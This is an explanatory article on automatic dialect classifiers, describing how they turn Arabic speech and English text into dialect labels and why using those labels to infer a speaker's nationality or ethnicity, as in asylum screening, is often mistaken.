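# Dialect classification tools and their misuse for profiling ethnic and national groups

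## What dialect classifiers are for, and why they can be turned against speakers

A dialect classifier is a program that assigns a sample of speech or writing to one of several regional or social varieties of a language. Given half a minute of an Arabic phone call, it might output "Egyptian" or "Iraqi". Engineers build these programs mainly so that speech recognisers, translation systems and telephone services work for people who do not speak the standard form of their language. But the way a person talks also gives clues to where they grew up and among whom, and governments can use those clues to judge a person's origin. Germany's asylum office runs dialect recognition software on applicants' voices, and the government of the Indian state of Maharashtra has announced a tool to pick out suspected Bangladeshi migrants by their speech.

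### Variety, dialect, accent, ethnolect

Linguists use *variety* as the neutral word for any form of a language, including the standard one. A *dialect* is a variety tied to a region or social group, with its own sounds, words and grammar. An *accent* is the pronunciation part of a dialect, or the trace of a first language in a second one, so two people can use the same words and grammar but have different accents. *The "Sprekend Nederland" project and its application to accent location* (van Leeuwen and Orr, 2016) uses *sociolect* for an accent shaped by social class and *ethnolect* where the group shares a cultural background, as an immigrant population might. A familiar example of an ethnolect is African American English, a rule-governed variety used by many, but not all, Black Americans and by some other people.

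Dialects differ in sound. For example, most Americans pronounce the r in "car", and most people in the south of England drop it. They also differ in words and grammar. *Learning to Recognize Dialect Features* (Demszky, Sharma and colleagues, 2020) lists 22 features of Indian English, including "only" used for emphasis ("I was there yesterday only") and a missing verb ("my parents from Gujarat"). Many of the 22 also occur in other kinds of English, and speakers of Indian English vary in which ones they use, how often and in what company. A single label hides this variation. Linguists therefore treat a dialect as a bundle of features that tend to occur together.

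### Four tasks that people confuse

Dialect identification programs distinguish dialects of one language, whereas language identification programs distinguish languages, such as Tamil and Korean. *Finnish Dialect Identification* (2021) describes a system built to tell 23 Finnish dialects apart, which reached 57 percent accuracy with transcripts alone and 85 percent with transcripts and audio.

Foreign-accent identification means guessing someone's first language from the way they speak a second. *Leveraging Native Language Speech for Accent Identification using Deep Siamese Networks* (2017) used telephone recordings of English spoken by native speakers of ten languages, including Hindi, Hungarian and Brazilian Portuguese. Several standard classifiers picked the right language for 37 to 45 percent of the test samples, compared with about 10 percent for random guessing. Speaker recognition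 tests whether two recordings come from the same person.

The confusion has a technical cause. *A segmentally-informed solution to automatic accent classification* points out that researchers reused acoustic models built for speaker recognition to classify accents. But success at one task is poor evidence of success at another. A program that never confuses Tamil with Korean may be useless for distinguishing the Tamil of two neighbouring districts, and a correct guess that someone's first language is Russian doesn't establish which country they come from.

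The line between a language and a dialect depends a good deal on politics. A 2007 US government evaluation required systems to distinguish Hindi from Urdu, which many linguists consider one language. Van Leeuwen and Orr report that one of the people who labelled the recordings said the two were very hard to tell apart. *NIST Language Recognition Evaluation* (Martin, Greenberg and colleagues, 2014), a review of that series of evaluations, refers to the "(non-)distinction between language and dialect". In the 2015 round, NIST put Haitian Creole in a "French" cluster and Brazilian Portuguese in an "Iberian" cluster with three kinds of Spanish. Someone has to choose the possible answers, which may not match the categories that speakers or linguists would choose.

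### What the tools are built to do

Most everyday uses of dialect classifiers are routine. A company training a speech recogniser can use one to check whether it has enough Scottish audio. A telephone service can direct callers to operators who understand them, and a social media platform can send a post in Moroccan Arabic to a translator or moderator who reads it.

Dialectologists also have reasons to want dialect classifiers. *Sprekend Nederland* ("The Netherlands Talking"), a project of the Dutch broadcaster NTR, aimed to map the country's accents and study attitudes towards them. In its first two months, about 5,000 people used its phone app to record themselves, report where they had lived and judge other people's voices, including whether they would like the speaker as a neighbour. Van Leeuwen and Orr saw the recordings as a way to develop automatic accent location.

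The best argument for dialect classifiers is that other systems fail dialect speakers and someone has to measure by how much. Kantharuban, Vulić and Korhonen (2023), in *Quantifying the Dialect Gap and its Correlates Across Languages*, tested machine translation on 30 dialects and speech recognition on 33, in seven languages each. A dialect's closeness to the best-served variety predicted performance consistently, while the wealth and size of its population did not. Vocabulary overlap with that variety had a correlation of 0.69 with translation quality from the dialect into English, and of 0.48 in the other direction. Better systems did not always close the gap. Two translation models each performed about equally well across the Mandarin dialects, while a third, which was better at Mandarin overall, had a significant gap between them.

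Kantharuban and colleagues worked with collections that already had dialect labels. Ordinary traffic has none, so an auditor who wants to run the same check on a live service needs a classifier to add them. Demszky and colleagues say the purpose of their tool is to let developers benchmark language software across and within dialects, and find and reduce bias against their speakers. *Voxlect* (2025), a benchmark for dialect classifiers in many languages, is likewise motivated by the uneven performance of speech systems.

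### An early sponsor

State security agencies also took an early interest. In 1996 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, held the first of its language recognition evaluations, in which laboratories run their systems on the same recordings. *The 1996 Language Recognition Evaluation Plan* (1996) has fifteen targets, six of which form dialect pairs: General and Southern American English, mainland and Taiwanese Mandarin, and Caribbean and Highland Spanish. Van Leeuwen and Orr write that accent recognition entered the series with this round.

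Each test segment held roughly 3, 10 or 30 seconds of telephone speech. For every segment and every target, a system had to output true or false, plus a score. NIST then graded the decisions by their expected cost:

Cost = C(miss) × P(miss | target) × P(target) + C(false alarm) × P(false alarm | non-target) × P(non-target)

A system can miss the target dialect, or it can raise a false alarm by reporting the dialect where it is absent. NIST gave both errors a weight of 1 and set the probability of a target to 0.5, although in the test each target would come up in about one of every fifteen trials. These assumptions are harmless for comparing laboratories, but they may not hold elsewhere. If one caller in a thousand speaks the target dialect, or if a false alarm gets someone jailed, the same system should be scored differently.

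Much of the audio came from CallFriend, a collection of telephone calls between friends and relatives. According to the Linguistic Data Consortium's *Description of the CallFriend telephone speech corpus for American English* (1997), the consortium gathered these calls mainly for a language identification project sponsored by the US Department of Defense. *Dialect Identification* (Higgins, Benson and colleagues, 1999) was a report to the Air Force's research laboratory, which also paid for the experiments in *Dialect identification using Gaussian Mixture Models* (Torres-Carrasquillo, Gleason and Reynolds, 2004).

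Sponsorship alone does not show that any agency used a dialect classifier on a real suspect, but the intended use was public. An MIT News article from April 2009 introduced Torres-Carrasquillo's research with the example of a wiretap on a suspected drug dealer. The translator can hear that the caller's Spanish is South American but cannot narrow it down to a region for agents to put under surveillance. The article suggests that a dialect identifier could make up for the translator's inexperience.

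### Dual use

A dual-use technology serves both a beneficial and a harmful purpose. Many such technologies take extra work to turn to harm, as when a chemist makes fertiliser into a bomb. A dialect classifier takes almost none, because the same label serves both purposes. The label "Moroccan Arabic" gets a post to a translator who can read it, but it also lets anyone else with access to the label infer that the writer is probably Moroccan. Better accuracy does not solve the problem, since it improves the profiling along with the service, and poor accuracy causes other harms when officials trust the result.

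Building the basic components also takes few resources. Demszky and colleagues trained detectors for ten grammatical features on 113 hand-written examples, about five contrasting pairs of sentences per feature (such as "every year inflation is there" and "every year there is inflation"). On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, these detectors averaged 0.848, compared with 0.842 for the same model trained on more than 9,000 labelled utterances. This makes it easier to build tools for the many dialects that have no labelled data, including tools for screening their speakers.

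The ethics section of the same paper warns that some dialects correlate with ethnicity or country of origin, which creates "a potential dual use risk" because someone could use the tool to profile people. It also warns against assuming that dialect features will improve other predictions, such as a lender's scoring of applicants. Like other stand-ins for demographic information, they could "give the appearance of improving accuracy while introducing spurious correlations", meaning statistical links that hold in the data at hand but not for the reason the user assumes. The burden would fall on groups that are already disadvantaged. The section offers the modest advice that developers should think about malicious use and misuse before they deploy or share such a tool.

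Kantharuban and colleagues went further and deliberately left out dialects tied to "identity features that may put people at risk", naming sexuality, gender and religion. They also wrote that their call for more dialect data does not apply where collecting it would go against the wishes or interests of the group. This rule is sensible, but it does not address national profiling. The study kept regional dialects, including sixteen varieties of Arabic for translation, and region is what a border official wants to know. The study did not produce a classifier, so the risk from it is small, but a team that built one for the same dialects could follow the same rule and still give an interior ministry a tool for national profiling.

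### Pronunciation as a test of belonging

People sorted strangers by their speech long before computers existed. In the Book of Judges, the men of Gilead hold the fords of the Jordan and make anyone who wants to cross say "shibboleth". They take those who say "sibboleth" for enemies from the tribe of Ephraim and kill them. In October 1937 the Dominican dictator Rafael Trujillo ordered his army to kill the Haitians living in the country's northwestern borderlands, and soldiers made many of their captives say *perejil*, the Spanish for parsley. In the popular account, which a University of Pennsylvania web page reproduces, whether a captive lived depended on how they pronounced the r. Turits (2002), in *A World Destroyed, A Nation Imposed*, gives a different picture, drawn largely from interviews with people who had lived there. Local guards had earlier used the word to decide who owed the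 yearly migration tax, and anyone who said the r clearly passed for native-born and did not pay. During the massacre, pronouncing it clearly saved nobody, by one survivor's account, and the soldiers took no interest in birth records either. Many of the perhaps 15,000 dead had been born in the Dominican Republic, and families with deep roots there often pronounced the word just as their neighbours did. Turits calls the test "evidently rigged" and largely a pretext. Soldiers often learned where Haitians lived from local officials.

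### From a voice to a decision

Getting from a recording to a decision about the speaker takes four inferences. Published accuracy figures, such as the 85 percent for Finnish, cover only the first. *Automatic dialect identification of extemporaneous, conversational, Latin American Spanish Speech* (1996) describes a system trained to recognise Cuban and Peruvian Spanish. If a police force ran that system on an intercepted call, it would have to make the other three inferences before reaching a decision about the caller.

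1. From sample to label. The program returns "Cuban". With only two dialects to choose from, it would have to return one of them for a caller from Santo Domingo too.

2. From label to group. The police conclude that the caller is a Cuban. But dialect and origin come apart all the time. The Linguistic Data Consortium sorted its American callers into "southern" and "non-southern" mainly by their vowels. The southern set took in some African American speakers whose families' roots might lie elsewhere, and some people in the other set said they had grown up in the southeast. For van Leeuwen and Orr, the full answer to "where is this person from?" is a probability spread over places that changes through a person's life. Boil it down to one average point, and someone who has lived on both coasts of the United States comes from the middle of the country.

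3. From group to an assumed trait or status. The police now suppose that this Cuban is in the country illegally, or belongs to a certain smuggling ring. Nothing in the caller's vowels bears on either. Whatever support the assumption has must come from other evidence, or from a prejudice about Cubans.

4. From assumption to decision. An officer orders surveillance, makes an arrest or merely asks for a second opinion. How much harm an error does at this point depends on what else the officer checks, and on whether the caller ever learns of the label and gets a chance to dispute it.

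## How a classifier turns speech or text into a dialect label

The classifier makes only the first of the four inferences, from sample to label. Classifiers have changed a great deal since the 1990s, but they still reduce a recording or text to a fixed number of measurements, then find the dialect whose speakers usually produce similar ones. Arabic is useful for tracing the changes because researchers have tried successive kinds of classifier on public collections of Arabic speech.

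### From sound wave to scores

A digital recording is a list of air-pressure measurements, often 16,000 per second, or 8,000 for a telephone call. A single measurement carries almost no information about speech, so the program cuts the recording into overlapping frames of about 25 milliseconds, short enough for the sound to stay roughly constant. For each frame it computes acoustic features, which are numbers that describe how much energy the sound has at low and high frequencies. In *Spoken Arabic Dialect Identification Using Phonotactic Modeling*, Biadsy, Hirschberg and Habash (2009) built a recogniser of Arabic sounds that started a new frame every 10 milliseconds and kept 39 numbers for each. Thirteen described the sound, thirteen described how fast those numbers were changing, and thirteen described how fast that change was speeding up or slowing down. Thirty seconds of speech became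 about 3,000 frames and 117,000 numbers.

Clips vary in length, but a classifier needs an input of fixed size, so the program condenses all the frames into one summary, usually a few hundred numbers long. It then uses the summary to compute a score for each dialect and labels the clip with the highest-scoring one. Older and newer systems differ mainly in how they make the summary.

### Statistics of sound sequences

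Biadsy and colleagues started from differences in how speakers of Arabic dialects pronounce the same words. In Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language of news and schooling, the word for "road" ends in a q. Egyptian and Levantine speakers replace the q with a catch in the throat, and Gulf and Iraqi speakers replace it with a g. The word for "handsome" begins with a g in Egypt and a y in the Gulf.

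To pick up such differences, the system first ran phone recognisers, programs that convert audio into a string of symbols for individual sounds. It used up to nine of them, some trained on Arabic and others on languages such as Hindi and German. The foreign ones helped because an Arabic recogniser typically has no symbol for the g that marks Egyptian speech, whereas an English one does. For each dialect and each recogniser, the researchers then built a trigram model, which estimates how probable a sound is given the two sounds before it. A new recording gets a perplexity from each model:

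Perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Here p₁ to p_N are the probabilities the model gives to the N sounds in the recording. If every sound had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. A low perplexity means the sounds come in an order typical of the dialect. Nine recognisers and five varieties give 45 perplexities. These form the fixed-length summary, which a standard statistical classifier converts into a label.

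The researchers tested the system on 150 speakers of each variety who were not in its training data. It correctly identified the variety (Gulf, Iraqi, Levantine, Egyptian or MSA) in 81.6 percent of 30-second clips, but in only 68.7 percent of 5-second clips. The paper warns that the MSA results may be inflated because the MSA audio came from news broadcasts and the rest from telephone calls. Without MSA, accuracy on 30-second clips was 78.5 percent. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the paper, which lists inferring a speaker's "regional origin and ethnicity" among the technology's benefits.

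### i-vectors and x-vectors

An i-vector summarises a recording by how it departs from speech in general. The method starts with a large statistical model of many people's speech, which sorts frames into overlapping clusters. Ali, Dehak and colleagues (2016), in *Automatic Dialect Detection in Arabic Broadcast Speech*, used 2,048 clusters. For each new recording, the program shifts the centres of the clusters to fit its frames, and strings the shifted centres together into one very long list, M. It then assumes that

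M = u + Tv

where u holds the centres for speech in general and T holds the main directions in which recordings differ from one another. The short list v states how far this recording goes in each direction, and v is the i-vector. Ali and colleagues used 400 numbers, which they then reduced to the four combinations that best separated their five varieties. Recordings also differ because of the speaker and the microphone, so an i-vector contains information about those too.

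An x-vector is a summary made by a neural network trained on labelled recordings. The network's first layers process the frames, a pooling layer averages the results over time, and later layers assign a label. Engineers use the numbers just after the pooling layer as the summary. *Advanced accent/dialect identification and accentedness assessment with multi-embedding models* (Ghorbani and Hansen, 2023) uses a newer version whose pooling layer can give more weight to the most important frames.

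### Self-supervised models

Labelled dialect recordings are scarce, but unlabelled speech is plentiful, and a self-supervised model can learn from it by predicting missing parts. In *Ara-Best-RQ*, Elleuch, Whetten and colleagues (2026) collected 5,640 hours of Arabic speech from YouTube, hid about 60 percent of the audio during training and had the model predict a coded version of the hidden parts. This training needed no dialect labels. To predict well, the model has to learn which sounds tend to follow which, and these patterns differ between dialects.

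The researchers then added a pooling layer and a classification layer and fine-tuned the model, continuing its training on a smaller labelled set with 53 hours of speech per dialect. The version with about 300 million parameters outperformed two versions twice its size.

In *ADI-20*, Elleuch, Mdhaffar and colleagues (2025) did much the same with Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet. They kept the part of Whisper that analyses sound and replaced the part that writes text with a dialect classifier.

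### Text

Text classifiers skip the audio steps. The oldest method counts n-grams, which are runs of n words or n characters. "How are you?" is *izzayyak* in Egyptian and *wash rak* in North African Arabic, so a single phrase can identify the dialect, but *shlonak* is used in both the Gulf and the Levant. Short character n-grams help because dialectal Arabic has no standard spelling, and two spellings of a word still share most of them. The classifier learns a weight for every n-gram in each dialect, then adds up each dialect's weights for the n-grams in the text.

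A fine-tuned language model replaces the counts with a network that has already learned from a large body of text and can take word order and context into account. Its weakness is that its training doesn't specify what counts as dialect. Demszky and colleagues trained such a model to separate transcripts of Indian and American conversations, and it made no errors on the test set. They then ranked the Indian transcripts in two ways, by the model's confidence that each was Indian and by the number of Indian English features a linguist had marked. The correlation between the rankings was −0.17, so the model's confidence was not a useful measure of how much dialect a transcript contained. The researchers suspect that the model relied on topics and names.

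Detectors of single grammatical features avoid some of these problems. Demszky and colleagues trained theirs on contrasting pairs of sentences, called minimal pairs. The sentence with the feature is a positive example and the other is a negative one, and both also serve as negative examples for unrelated features. Adding up the detectors' outputs and dividing by the number of words gives a dialect density. The densities correlated with the linguist's ranking at 0.70 but separated Indian from American transcripts with only 85 percent accuracy. The model that ignored the dialect was more accurate, so someone choosing by accuracy alone would pick it.

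The detectors did well on features marked by a particular word, such as "and all" at the end of a list, but they did no better than guessing on a few features that depend on grammar or meaning, including nouns like "musics".

### Why the shares always add up to 100 percent

Most modern classifiers, whether for speech or text, end with the same formula. The last layer gives each label i a raw score z_i, which can be any number, and the softmax function turns the raw scores into positive shares:

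share of label i = exp(z_i) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

K is the number of labels, and exp(z) is the constant 2.718… raised to the power z. Suppose that a classifier has four labels and produces these raw scores for a recording:

| Label | Raw score | exp(raw score) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf | 3.0 | 20.09 | 85.0% |
| Levantine | 1.0 | 2.72 | 11.5% |
| Egyptian | −0.5 | 0.61 | 2.6% |
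| North African | −1.5 | 0.22 | 0.9% |

The third column adds up to 23.63. Dividing each entry by that total gives the shares, which therefore sum to one.

Suppose an Iraqi speaks into the same program, which has no Iraqi label. The recording fits none of the four dialects well, and every raw score is five points lower: −2, −4, −5.5 and −6.5. The shares don't change, because lowering every score by the same amount divides the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number. The program still returns "Gulf, 85 percent". Softmax depends only on how the labels' scores compare with one another, so the shares can't show that every label fits poorly.

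An unfamiliar dialect sometimes produces nearly even shares rather than such a lopsided result, and a careful developer can have the program return no label when no share is large. But the formula doesn't guarantee that the shares will be even. NIST's 1996 evaluation required a separate true or false for each dialect, so a system could reject them all.

Elleuch, Mdhaffar and colleagues point out that ADI-17, a widely used collection of Arabic speech with labels for 17 countries, has no label for Tunisia, Bahrain or Modern Standard Arabic. A classifier trained only on ADI-17 therefore has to assign every Tunisian to another country. Their replacement, ADI-20, adds all three labels but leaves out Somalia and Eritrea, for which they had trouble finding audio.

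### What "85 percent Gulf Arabic" means

The 85 percent is a share of the model's score. It is a probability only if the model is calibrated for the people being tested, which means that about 85 percent of their recordings labelled "85 percent Gulf" are in Gulf Arabic. Training tends to improve calibration on recordings like the training data, but calibration can fail on other recordings, and researchers can measure how large the error is.

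One reason is that the mix of speakers changes. Suppose the four-label program is perfectly calibrated on a test with equal numbers from each region, and a company in Amman then installs it on a telephone line where 85 percent of callers speak Levantine Arabic and 5 percent speak each of the others. Multiplying the program's share for each dialect by that dialect's frequency among callers corrects for the new mix. Gulf's share of 0.85 becomes 0.85 × 0.05 = 0.0425, and Levantine's share of 0.115 becomes 0.115 × 0.85 = 0.098. Dividing each by the total for all four dialects, 0.142, gives a probability of about 30 percent for Gulf and 69 percent for Levantine. Levantine is therefore the better guess, although the program gave Gulf the larger share.

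The other reason is that the recordings change. Sullivan, Elmadany and Abdul-Mageed (2023), in *On the Robustness of Arabic Speech Dialect Identification*, ran a classifier on 1.7 million utterances from YouTube videos found by searching for the names of Arab cities. A third of the utterances got a top share above 87.84 percent, and another third got between 54.24 and 87.84 percent. If these shares were probabilities, the model would have been right at least 47 percent of the time, even if it got everything in the bottom third wrong. But its label matched the country of the city searched for in only 26.6 percent of utterances.

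The search term is a poor guide to dialect, so some of the mismatches were not model errors. A native speaker checked a sample of mismatches from four countries and found that about 75 percent of the utterances did not belong to the country searched for. But the model had identified the correct dialect for only 11 percent of those. Even counting 11 percent of all the mismatches as correct would raise the model's accuracy to only about 35 percent.

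### Accuracy on Arabic speech since 2016

In 2016, Ali, Dehak and colleagues reported 59.2 percent accuracy in classifying speech as Egyptian, Gulf, Levantine, North African or Modern Standard Arabic, and 60.2 percent when they merged the scores of two systems. Crowd workers had labelled the test audio, which came from Al Jazeera. Word counts alone reached about 45 percent, and i-vectors contributed most to the accuracy. The researchers' program for distinguishing Arabic from English made no errors.

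A public challenge in 2017 used a similar collection, ADI-5. Ali, Vogel and Renals (2017), in *Speech Recognition Challenge in the Wild*, describe 53.6 hours of training audio and a test of 1,492 utterances, again from Al Jazeera, on which their baseline system scored 57.2 percent. Shon, Ali and Glass (2017), in *MIT-QCRI Arabic Dialect Identification System for the 2017 Multi-Genre Broadcast Challenge*, reached 75 percent. Bulut, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *UTD-CRSS Submission for MGB-3 Arabic Dialect Identification*, reached 79.8 percent with a system they corrected after the challenge. *Learning Intonation Pattern Embeddings for Arabic Dialect Identification* (2020) lists results of up to 81.4 percent for later work on these recordings.

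ADI-17 is much larger, with about 3,000 hours of training audio from YouTube programmes. Researchers usually report results on it as an F1 score out of 100, which combines the share of a dialect's clips that the program finds with how often the program is right when it names that dialect. The scores in the table are all for the same test recordings, though the researchers averaged across dialects in slightly different ways.

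| Kind of model | F1 on ADI-17 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| i-vector | 60.6 | Sullivan, Elmadany and Abdul-Mageed |
| x-vector | 72.4 | Sullivan, Elmadany and Abdul-Mageed |
| Network trained from scratch for this task | 94.9 | Sullivan, Elmadany and Abdul-Mageed |
| HuBERT (self-supervised), fine-tuned | 92.1 | Sullivan, Elmadany and Abdul-Mageed |
| Whisper, fine-tuned | 95.8 | Elleuch, Mdhaffar and colleagues |

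The same Whisper system scored 94.8 percent on the 20 labels of ADI-20 in 2025. Elleuch, Whetten and colleagues raised accuracy on that test to 96.0 percent in 2026.

These scores are for recordings that resemble the training data. When Elleuch, Mdhaffar and colleagues ran their best system on television dramas, its F1 dropped to 62.7. *ELYADATA & LIA at NADI 2025* (2025) reports a similar drop for the winner of the 2025 round of NADI, a yearly contest in Arabic dialect identification, from 98.1 percent on the validation recordings available during development to 79.8 percent on the final test.

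The 2026 contest tested how well classifiers handle unfamiliar recordings. Sullivan, Talafha and colleagues (2026), in *NADI 2026*, collected new recordings of 18 city dialects from six countries. They told the teams only that the countries were among the 20 labels of ADI-20, so that no system could rule out any of the labels in advance. The organisers' own system scored 81.2 percent on familiar recordings and 28.7 percent on the new ones. The best of the twelve teams reached 56.2 percent. A different team won on expected cost, a measure based on NIST's, so the ranking depends on how errors are counted. The organisers concluded that the task may have been too difficult. Still, the 56 percent is a better guide than the 96 percent to how a classifier would perform on strangers, because their recordings rarely match the training data.

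### Why finer labels are harder

Classifiers do better on the 17 countries in ADI-17 than on the five regions in ADI-5. However, ADI-17 has more than fifty times as much training audio, and its test clips come from the same platform as its training clips, whereas the ADI-5 test audio came from a different recording setup than its training audio. Comparing scores on the two collections therefore can't show how finer labels affect accuracy.

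Classifiers can confuse neighbouring dialects because these share most of their features, and a national border seldom coincides with a sharp change in speech. The 2009 system recognised Egyptian best and did worst on Gulf and Iraqi, which it often confused. Some linguists classify Iraqi as a kind of Gulf Arabic. The Whisper system mistook Jordanians for Lebanese, Palestinians or Syrians, and Bahrainis for Emiratis or Qataris. Many of these errors would disappear with regional labels, because the correct country and the predicted one would fall in the same region.

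Finer labels also leave fewer examples for each. ADI-17 has 31 times as much Iraqi audio as Jordanian. For written Arabic, where a program can't use accent, *Automatic Arabic Dialect Identification Systems for Written Texts* (2020) lists neural systems with F1 scores between 48 and 58 at labeling text as one of 25 city dialects or Modern Standard Arabic.

Speakers also switch between varieties, which makes classification harder. In the Al Jazeera recordings, human labellers judged 53 percent of the segments from presumed Gulf speakers to be Modern Standard Arabic and only 41 percent to be Gulf Arabic. When Kuwaitis and Qataris both speak Modern Standard Arabic, a program has little to distinguish them by.

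### General audio models

A developer can now build a dialect classifier from a speech model that wasn't designed for dialects. The HuBERT model in the table was trained only on English audio before Sullivan, Elmadany and Abdul-Mageed fine-tuned it on Arabic. They also tried a cruder method without fine-tuning, in which they sorted HuBERT's internal values into 1,000 clusters, counted how often each cluster occurred in a clip, and trained a single-layer classifier on the counts. This method reached an F1 of 51.4 on the 17 countries, compared with less than 1 for always guessing the most common label. HuBERT therefore captured much of the information that separates Arabic dialects before it was trained on any Arabic.

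Models trained for other speech tasks probably carry information about accent because those tasks require it. A transcription model has to cope with several pronunciations of one word, so its internal values differ between them. Accent also helps a speaker recognition model tell people apart. Ghorbani and Hansen found that summaries from language recognition and speaker recognition models both carried information about accent, and that combining them with a purpose-built accent model worked better than using the accent model alone.

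In the 2026 contest, a team called Lynx used an Arabic transcription model from Cohere without changing it. The team trained a small classifier on the model's internal values and another on the words in its transcripts. Lynx came third with 53.5 percent, less than three points behind the winner.

Classifiers still need some labelled data, but not much. When Elleuch, Mdhaffar and colleagues cut the ADI-17 training set to 10 hours per country, less than 6 percent of the whole, Whisper's F1 dropped only from 95.7 to 93.0. They have also published their trained models, so users can label Arabic speech by country without training a classifier themselves.

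## From a dialect label to a claim about ethnicity or nationality

An official who records a speaker as Syrian because a program labeled the recording "Syrian Arabic" has made the second of the four inferences, from label to group. That inference can be wrong even if the label is correct and every dialectologist who hears the recording agrees with it.

People pick up a dialect from the family, neighbours and schoolmates they grow up among, and they often adjust it when they move. Nationality is a legal status that a state usually grants by birth, descent or naturalisation. Ethnicity depends on ancestry, culture and how people see themselves and one another. Speech is evidence of socialisation, meaning where and among whom someone learned to talk, and only indirect evidence of nationality or ethnicity. In *Language Analysis for the Determination of Origin (LADO)*, Matras (2025) describes guidelines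 that a group of linguists published in 2004 for using speech to check asylum applicants' backgrounds. Under these guidelines, analysts should report a person's likely socialisation in a named speech community rather than a place of origin.

### Levantine Arabic across four populations

Syrians, Lebanese, Jordanians and Palestinians speak Levantine Arabic, which is a dialect continuum. Speech differs little between neighbouring towns, but the differences add up over distance, and no sharp line separates one dialect from the next. State borders cut across the continuum, as the border between India and Bangladesh cuts across Bengali.

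In *NADI 2024*, Abdul-Mageed, Keleg and colleagues (2024) measured how much written Arabic dialects overlap. They collected 75 dialectal tweets from each of 14 Arab countries and recruited three native speakers from each of nine countries as judges. Every judge read every tweet and decided whether a speaker of one of their own country's dialects could have written it. A tweet counted as valid for a country if one of that country's judges said yes and another said yes or maybe. The table gives the results for tweets from the Levant.

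| Tweets posted from | Valid in Palestinian Arabic (of 75) | Valid in Syrian Arabic (of 75) |
|---|---|---|
| Palestine | 61 | 46 |
| Syria | 25 | 64 |
| Jordan | 47 | 36 |
| Lebanon | 24 | 46 |

Most of the tweets from Jordan could pass as Palestinian, and most of those from Palestine or Lebanon could pass as Syrian. Speech gives more clues than writing, but Elleuch and colleagues still found errors for Jordanian speakers.

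Even if the speech in a recording could only be Palestinian, it would not establish the speaker's nationality. Palestinian refugees and their descendants live in Jordan, Lebanon and Syria. Most of those in Jordan are Jordanian citizens, while most of those in Lebanon and Syria have no citizenship. Two cousins with the same accent can therefore have different legal statuses. A Palestinian who grew up in Damascus may also sound much like their Syrian neighbours.

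### Kurdish and Arabic in Syria

Syria's Kurds mostly speak Kurmanji, a form of Kurdish also common in Turkey and the far north of Iraq, and many speak Arabic too. Many Iraqi Kurds speak Sorani, which is quite different. So people from the same state or ethnic group can speak different languages or varieties.

The linguist Matras has written counter-analyses for people appealing against asylum refusals in the UK. Human analysts judged the speech in the cases he describes, but they made the same inference that a user of a classifier would. He picked cases where the official analysis failed, so they show how the inference goes wrong but not how often.

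A young man said he came from a Syrian village two kilometres from the Iraqi border. European powers drew that border in the early twentieth century, and people on both sides speak very similar Kurmanji. His family had moved to a refugee camp in Iraq when he was eight, and he later worked in Iraq. Sprakab, a Swedish company that analysed speech for the British government, concluded that he spoke the Kurmanji of northern Iraq. It added that he was unlikely to be Syrian because Arabic had not clearly influenced his speech. Its consultant came from Armenia, had never visited Syria and knew no Arabic.

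The counter-analysis found Arabic loanwords, including those for "animals" and "political party", and forms from both Syria and Iraq. The man's phrase for "my mother", *diya min*, was more likely in Syria, whereas Iraqis would say *deyka min*. His word for "here" pointed to Iraq, and he switched between two forms for "she said". A tribunal accepted that this mixture fitted the life he had described. The label "Northern Iraqi" fairly described part of his speech, but it was no reason to doubt that he was Syrian.

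In another case, a seventeen-year-old who said he was from Qamishli, in northern Syria, had been speaking Kurmanji for about five minutes when the interviewer told him to continue in his "mother tongue". The Kurdish phrase literally means the language of your mother. The boy said his mother came from Iraq and had spoken Sorani to him. The interviewer refused to guide him further, so he switched to Sorani. Verified, another Swedish company, correctly identified the language and reported that it was not indigenous to Syria. The Home Office refused him asylum, but withdrew the decision after the counter-analysis supplied a full transcript and translation.

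Not everyone agrees that analysts should account for such histories. Matras cites a 2020 reply by Jim Hoskin and two colleagues, who argue that the purpose of the analysis is to establish a primary place of socialisation. In their view, the influence of other languages and dialects is "inherently unknowable" and so cannot be considered in the evaluation. If someone moved at eight, this approach leaves out the most likely explanation of how they talk, though it is reasonable for someone who has lived in one town among speakers of one dialect.

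### African American English and the census

African American English (AAE) is named after an ethnic group, so it is easy to equate the dialect with the group. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, introduced a widely used AAE classifier and pointed out that the dialect's speakers and the group's members are not all the same people. *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017) makes the same point.

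Twitter profiles did not state users' race, so Blodgett and colleagues used US census data instead. They started with an archive of 16 billion tweets from 2013 and kept those with coordinates inside a census blockgroup, an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 residents. After they removed retweets, links and other messages unlike casual conversation, 59.2 million tweets by 2.8 million users remained. For each user, the researchers averaged the shares of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian residents in the places the user had tweeted from. Someone who always tweeted from a blockgroup that was 60 percent Black got 0.6 for that category, whatever their own race.

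The model has one category of words for each of the four groups. During training, it goes through the tweets again and again and reassigns each word to a category at random, with these probabilities:

P(category k) ∝ (how common the word is in category k) × (N_k + α × π_k) / (N + α)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". N is the number of other words in the tweet, N_k is how many of them are currently in category k, and π_k is the user's census share for that category. The constant α sets the weight of the neighbourhood's census figures. The researchers set it to 10, so these figures count like ten extra words, six of them in the African American category for the user above. The sampled tweets averaged 9.4 words, so the neighbourhood counted about as much as the text.

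After 300 rounds of training, the model has assigned words that are common in tweets from Black neighbourhoods to the African American category. A tweet from such a neighbourhood can still score low for that category if its words are common elsewhere. The trained model can also score new text without location data.

Blodgett and colleagues then checked whether the category matched what linguists know about AAE. They tested 31 spellings that reflect AAE pronunciation, such as "sholl" for "sure" and "talmbout" for "talking about". Thirty were at least as probable in the African American category as in the others, and thirteen were at least 100 times as probable. The exception was "brotha", which seems to have passed into general use. The habitual "be", as in "I be tripping", was about 12 times as common in tweets by users who scored at least 80 percent for African American language as in tweets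 by users who scored that high for white-aligned language.

These checks support the claim that the model finds AAE-like language, but they do not establish any author's race. The researchers called the census figures "a rough proxy" for the likely demographics of the author and the neighbourhood. Not all of the model's categories corresponded to groups of people. An early version with only two categories put Spanish words in the African American one. In the final version, foreign words collected in the "Asian" category, and users' scores for it correlated at only 0.29 with the Asian share of their neighbourhoods.

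The researchers put the model to good use in language identification. A popular program for identifying languages labelled 13.2 percent of the African American-aligned tweets as not English, compared with 7.6 percent of the white-aligned ones. Adding their model to the program nearly eliminated the gap. The program only has to determine whether a text is English, which doesn't require knowing the author's race.

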